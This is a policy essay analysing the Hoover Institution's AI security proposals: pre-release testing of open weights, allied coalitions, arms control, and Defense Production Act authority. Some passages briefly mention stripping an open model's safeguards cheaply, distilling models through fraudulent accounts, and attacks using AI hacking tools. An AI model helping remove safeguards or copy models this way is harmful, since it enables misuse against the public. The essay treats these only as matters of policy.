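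Keeping weights private only partly protects against a rival catching up. Zelikow and colleagues concede that spies could steal them, and want better security at closed companies as well. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that federal investigators concluded Chinese developers did this by using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk.

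### An example: testing a model that is good at biology

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model with strong biological skills and has not decided whether to host it or publish its weights. Zelikow and colleagues explicitly ask for tests with the safeguards removed and after fine-tuning on data an adversary might use. The other differences in the table follow from the reasons they give.

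| Question for the evaluators | If the company hosts the model | If anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version should they test? | The model together with its filters, account checks and monitoring | The model without any of these protections |
| What about further training? | They check any fine-tuning service the company offers, which it can supervise. | They train versions as an adversary might and test those too. |
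| What about later improvements? | They test again when the company changes the model. | They leave a margin for techniques that do not exist yet. |
| What if they are wrong? | The company can block users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. | Nobody can recall it, so approval needs stronger evidence. |

In both cases evaluators would have to learn whether the model helps real people, and that takes time. Hong's trial ran for eight weeks, and the results appeared six months later. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and by mid-September CAISI had assessed its successor. Evaluators who relied on computer tests could keep up with new models, but those tests would probably have overstated the danger in 2025.

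They would also have to decide what to compare the model with. Bengio and colleagues discuss "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. On that measure, a model only slightly better than one already in circulation should usually pass. But they warn that a series of such releases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase in risk.

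### Is the presumption a mandate?

Zelikow told Movroydis that his group "did not call for regulatory mandates to try to ban research". Read narrowly, this is consistent with the presumption, since a company could research freely and still have to wait before publishing the weights. But he also said that the group's approach works "without relying on preventive mandates", and a rule that forbids release until someone has tested the model would be a preventive mandate.

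The essay leaves open whether the presumption is advice or a mandate, and does not say who would enforce it. Zelikow and his coauthors say that new legislation may be needed, and that better-informed governments may choose to regulate the distribution of weights, or even who may create more advanced AI. Without new laws, they would rely on civil liability for dangerous products. Liability is a weak deterrent here because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when a stranger has modified an open model. The most careless developer will ignore the presumption if it is only advice, so Zelikow would do better to defend it as a mandate.

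### The case for openness

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed the same risks and did not take sides. It found the future too uncertain for a fixed long-term strategy, and advised the government to keep evaluating open models and build the capacity to respond. Zelikow and his co-authors quote this advice with approval and add a presumption that the NTIA had not adopted. They have a good reason to go further, because a government that waits for evidence can still act against a hosted model once the evidence arrives, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded and can act only against later models.

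Open weights still have considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights let people with far less money study and adapt one, for example to a language that the big companies neglect. A hospital or law firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines. More outsiders can look for flaws. Even in its warning about GLM-5.3, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's skills can help people who defend computer systems.

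By late 2026, some of the strongest support for open weights in Washington came from people worried about China. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that the United States was running a risk by not competing seriously in low-cost open models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On this view, an American company that withholds its weights does not stop people from getting open models, because customers download a Chinese one instead. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against testing before release, which OpenAI did in 2025 while still publishing its models.

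### When the best open models are Chinese

The fullest official account of the problem is a report published on November 20, 2026, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months asking why American companies build on Chinese models. They examined records from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that the models were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. One purpose of the inquiry was to learn whether American policy gives firms an affordable alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

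The chairs compare the trend with Huawei's network equipment. Small carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a record of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These are sensible protections against dependence on a rival and against hidden flaws in its software.

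Purchasing rules do little about misuse, because a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 is not seeking a federal contract. The chairs report that anyone can strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither a South Korean purchasing rule nor an American rule on releasing weights would have stopped the break-ins.

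An allied rule could still govern the allies' own developers and make the largest download sites remove dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues expect such removals to hinder casual offenders but not determined ones. The allies can also test Chinese releases quickly and warn about dangerous ones. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so the supply may shrink for reasons that Washington does not control.

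### If nothing stops the spread

Zelikow and colleagues write that their restrictions "can mitigate proliferation, not prevent it", and that both governments and criminal networks will probably obtain some of what they want. They devote two sentences to what follows if limits fail altogether, concluding that governments will have even more need to evaluate every threat at the frontier, acquire the AI for countermeasures, and work with private companies. They recommend the same measures if limits succeed.

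One would expect the plan to shift toward preparedness, since a society that cannot keep dangerous tools from its enemies has to withstand their use. Bengio and colleagues list possible measures: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics, dividing computer networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the others, and keeping backups offline. They also found little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against threats that involve AI.

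Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, are more pessimistic. Their November paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, agrees with much of the Hoover plan and calls for a large government effort to explore what threats AI could create. They saw no sign yet that AI lets small groups endanger a whole nation, but thought this might be true only of the technology at the time. They wrote that they had found no satisfactory response to a future in which AI does give small groups that power, which they call "extreme democratization". Safeguards are brittle, open models follow close behind the leaders, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. Civil defense does not depend on controlling the models, but they doubt that it will get funding, because governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against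 threats that may never arrive.

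## Working with allies and private companies

Zelikow and his colleagues believe the United States cannot build a defense against dangerous AI by itself. Frontier AI depends on researchers from many countries, on chips and chipmaking tools that cross several borders, and on investors around the world. Zelikow told Movroydis that Americans may at first see the problem as purely American, but that it was "born multinational". Allies could pool their experts, research results, energy and capital.

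The institution that leads the threat assessments would belong to several countries from the start. It would pass relevant findings to regulators but would not regulate anyone itself, since each country makes its own rules. Its lack of regulatory power should also make companies more willing to show it their models.

### Three circles

| Circle | Work | Members | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
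| Coalition for AI defense | Studying the most dangerous capabilities and developing countermeasures, largely in secret | The United States and Britain, then selected allies | Outside |
| Producers and suppliers | Agreeing on the responsible supply of computing power and spreading safety guidance | Countries that control the supply chain, and the wider community of safety institutes | Welcome in the suppliers' group if it creates an institute of its own |
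| Open scientific community | Sharing research and informing political leaders | Any interested country | Already takes part |

The defense group would grow out of the partnership between the British and American institutes. Zelikow and colleagues warn against defaulting to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because it began with wartime cooperation on intercepted communications. They would borrow its habits of trust and counterintelligence, but not necessarily its membership. They expected how to approach other allies to be among the hardest decisions of 2025, but they name no candidates and set no conditions for joining.

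Nuclear history helps explain the caution. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI*, recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime bomb project, had no say in its decisions, and could not get access to the bomb afterwards. Relations with Britain recovered, but the allies kept arguing about nuclear sharing until 1963, mainly over France and West Germany. Eisenhower moved toward more sharing, Kennedy retreated from it, and their choices helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Zelikow and his co-authors draw no rule from this history, but one lesson might be that allies should settle who sees what and who decides what before they contribute, while they still have something to bargain with.

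A suppliers' group looks feasible because only a few places outside China control the hardware, chiefly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Zelikow and colleagues would include China, much as allies who plan their nuclear defense together also belong to the wider Nuclear Suppliers Group. This part of the plan is muddled, because in one version members would enforce safety rules by withholding chips. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, which could hardly help run a policy of denying chips to itself. China would also have to sit beside Taiwan, whose participation in international bodies Beijing usually resists. Safety talks and chip controls would work better in separate bodies.

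Zelikow and colleagues take the panel behind Bengio's international safety report as their model for the open scientific community. They compare the panel with the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together from 1957 onward and later influenced official talks. China and others wanted to move the panel into the United Nations. Zelikow and colleagues feared political pressure and delay there, and suggested partnering with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or placing the panel within the network of safety institutes. China belonged to neither, so either choice would need a special arrangement to keep it involved.

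### The trouble with arms control

Zelikow and colleagues doubt that older arms treaties offer a good model for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons they bargained over, whereas companies control advanced AI. The successful treaties also depended on some shared understanding of what each side needed for its security and how inspectors could check compliance, which governments do not yet have for AI. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union needed eighteen years to reach what Zelikow and colleagues count as their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and by then the worst of the confrontation had passed. The universal agreements on biological and chemical weapons are also discouraging precedents.

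But the eighteen years can also be a reason for governments to start talks early, since agreement may take that long. Talks can produce something useful before they produce limits, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban.

Zelikow and colleagues are more open to a trade like Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under that plan, a new agency would help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses, and would monitor their compliance. In one AI version, the leading countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that agreed to regulate AI at home. In another, companies would share benefits in return for government support on the way to AGI. The essay takes no position on either idea, because governments have not yet worked out their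 relations with the companies.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat Atoms for Peace as a warning because some of its technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article. An AI version could avoid some of that danger by giving members access to hosted models, which a provider can cut off, rather than chips or weights.

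### What allies and rivals have done since 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes. Belfield lists the countries as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany and Italy. The defense group is harder to observe because the most sensitive work would not be public, but the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that the original partnership survived a change of president.

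The nearest thing to a suppliers' group is Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains for chips and AI that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Israel and others. It is more about reliable supply than safe use.

Washington still acts largely alone on chip exports. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The rule could give the allies more time. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US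 chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because the data centers are overseas, enforcement will depend on other governments, which is a good argument for a suppliers' group without China.

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the two countries would also exchange norms for testing models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

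Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on the day the chip rule took effect and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

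These contacts fit the role that Zelikow and his co-authors gave China. The two governments are discussing common dangers without sharing their most sensitive research. They reached this point sooner than would be expected from the nuclear precedent, but a dialogue and a reporting channel do not limit what either side can build.

### What companies would give and receive

Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that governments will match the companies' capital, staff and experience. CAISI's budget was $10 million, less than a senior AI researcher at a top laboratory can earn, according to Ferguson's Hoover working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Governments can strengthen their national laboratories and fund universities, but companies would have to do most of the work.

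They would contribute models, computing time and some of their best people. All three are scarce, and a training run for the government takes capacity away from a commercial one. Some companies might set up subsidiaries for the secret work, at the price of a more complicated organization. In return governments could offer:

- contracts that run for years and do not depend on annual budgets, and perhaps capital;
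- faster permits and access to electricity for a few urgent defense projects, which Zelikow and colleagues think more achievable than easier rules for every data center;
- access to government data, clearer copyright rules, and help with immigration for foreign staff;
- counterintelligence, and protection for data centers, which enemies can easily find and attack.

A company could use government favors to crush its competitors. Zelikow and his colleagues would not allow this, and they note that the American government used to limit how far favored firms could expand into related businesses or take over rivals. They also note that the law defined the duties of railroads as "common carriers." They do not specify which services AI companies would have to offer, or to whom.

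The bargain also creates a conflict of interest that they do not address. They acknowledge that governments would have a stake in the profits of the companies they rely on, and that an institute's adverse finding could expose a company to ruinous lawsuits. The institute would be judging a supplier that its own government could not do without.

### The Defense Production Act

Zelikow and his co-authors base the partnership's legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950. They quote a clause in Title III that lets the president "make provision" for moving new technologies from commercial research into defense. They say the clause is enough to set up the partnership, which is plausible, and that it also lets the president force companies to take part, which seems to be a mistake. Title III works through purchases, loans and similar support, and the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating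 the Defense Production Act* calls it assistance.

The power to compel comes from Title I, which lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before any others, and allocate scarce materials and services. Zelikow and colleagues write that the government could use it to "commandeer" production from chip companies such as Nvidia. That word is too strong, because the company still fills an order under a contract, and Congress let the separate power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Before controlling the general civilian market in a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense. Ordering researchers to train a harmful model would be a much stranger use of Title I than a familiar one such as ordering chips.

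Most of the act is also temporary. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them for short periods, most recently to September 30, 2026. In August the Congressional Research Service (2026) described a bill that would add five years. The president's authority therefore depends on the extension in force, which is a weak basis for a partnership meant to last decades.

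A few sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them, 50 U.S.C. 4558, covers voluntary agreements and gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate at the government's request. Zelikow and his co-authors do not mention it, although it suits their plan better than the powers they cite.

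Compulsion would fit badly with a multinational effort. Zelikow and colleagues advise against relying on nationalization or "blunt coercion". They say enough employees must believe that the work protects many countries, not just one. Employees who do not believe this can resign. If the United States claimed chips exclusively for itself, allied customers would also lose access to them and have little reason to keep sharing their secrets.

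Secrecy raises a similar difficulty. Zelikow and colleagues warn that American rules on exporting military technology obstruct work with foreigners, and many of the best researchers are foreigners. Leaving civilian institutes in charge may reassure allies, but it would not remove the need for security clearances. Funding is easier to share, since Congress has already allowed firms in certain foreign countries to count as domestic sources for Title III assistance.

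### Critics and rival strategies

Direct criticism of the essay appears scarce. One example is in *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review by MINT Lab, a research group that studies the ethics of AI. In one sentence, the review faults several proposals, including the Hoover essay and Belfield's paper, for addressing what would work but not "who would fight to prevent it, and why?"

The complaint is fair, because Zelikow and colleagues consider what companies need but not how an intelligence agency would avoid sharing its files or how open-weight developers would lobby. Such resistance can be effective. Ferguson, citing Politico, says opposition from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, led to the postponement of Trump's AI order in May 2026, even though the order asked companies only for voluntary cooperation.

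Other critics attack the wider approach. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), as summarized by MINT Lab, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race to AGI is largely a Western creation. People who believe it cut corners on safety and hurry AI into military use, which helps make it true. Official Chinese statements put more emphasis on modernizing the economy. MINT Lab thinks this criticism applies most to open advocates of American dominance. It applies less to the essay, because defenses against criminals and runaway models are useful whether or not China is racing. But a secret allied program to train harmful models in the name of "democratic advantage" would look like part of a race to anyone in Beijing who learned of it.

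Belfield would take the coalition further by having allied governments and companies jointly train frontier models, up to and including AGI, in shared and heavily guarded facilities. He ranks this above purely private or national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the one on legitimacy is less convincing because he expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting its allies. But he points out that the allies have leverage, which the essay overlooks. With Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy, they could threaten to start a project without the United States.

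Schmidt soon backed a different idea, deterrence by sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one state aggressively tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would disable the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centers, and this threat should deter states from trying. To keep the arrangement stable, states would make clear in advance how they might escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

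Both plans need good intelligence about rivals, but they conflict over data centers. Under the essay's plan, governments would defend the centers, while the deterrence plan works only if the centers stay vulnerable. A secret laboratory full of harmful models might also be the kind of project a rival would sabotage.

Ferguson disagrees with the essay's view of arms control. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should want them now because it is behind and fears an American attack. He warns that Beijing might otherwise try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there. He wants the United States and China to use their "duopoly" to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos. That goal was out of date within months, when Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, but an agreement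 could still cover more capable models that nobody has released.

Dodge and Hochberg reply that China would cheat and that inspectors could not catch it, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Their objection is convincing against limits on how people use a model, but weaker against limits on the largest training runs, which, as Belfield points out, need huge, visible data centers and chips from very few suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States deny China chips, tools and talent as broadly as possible. But export controls also require someone to keep track of chips, and their own examples of smuggling and rented access show how difficult that is even without a treaty.
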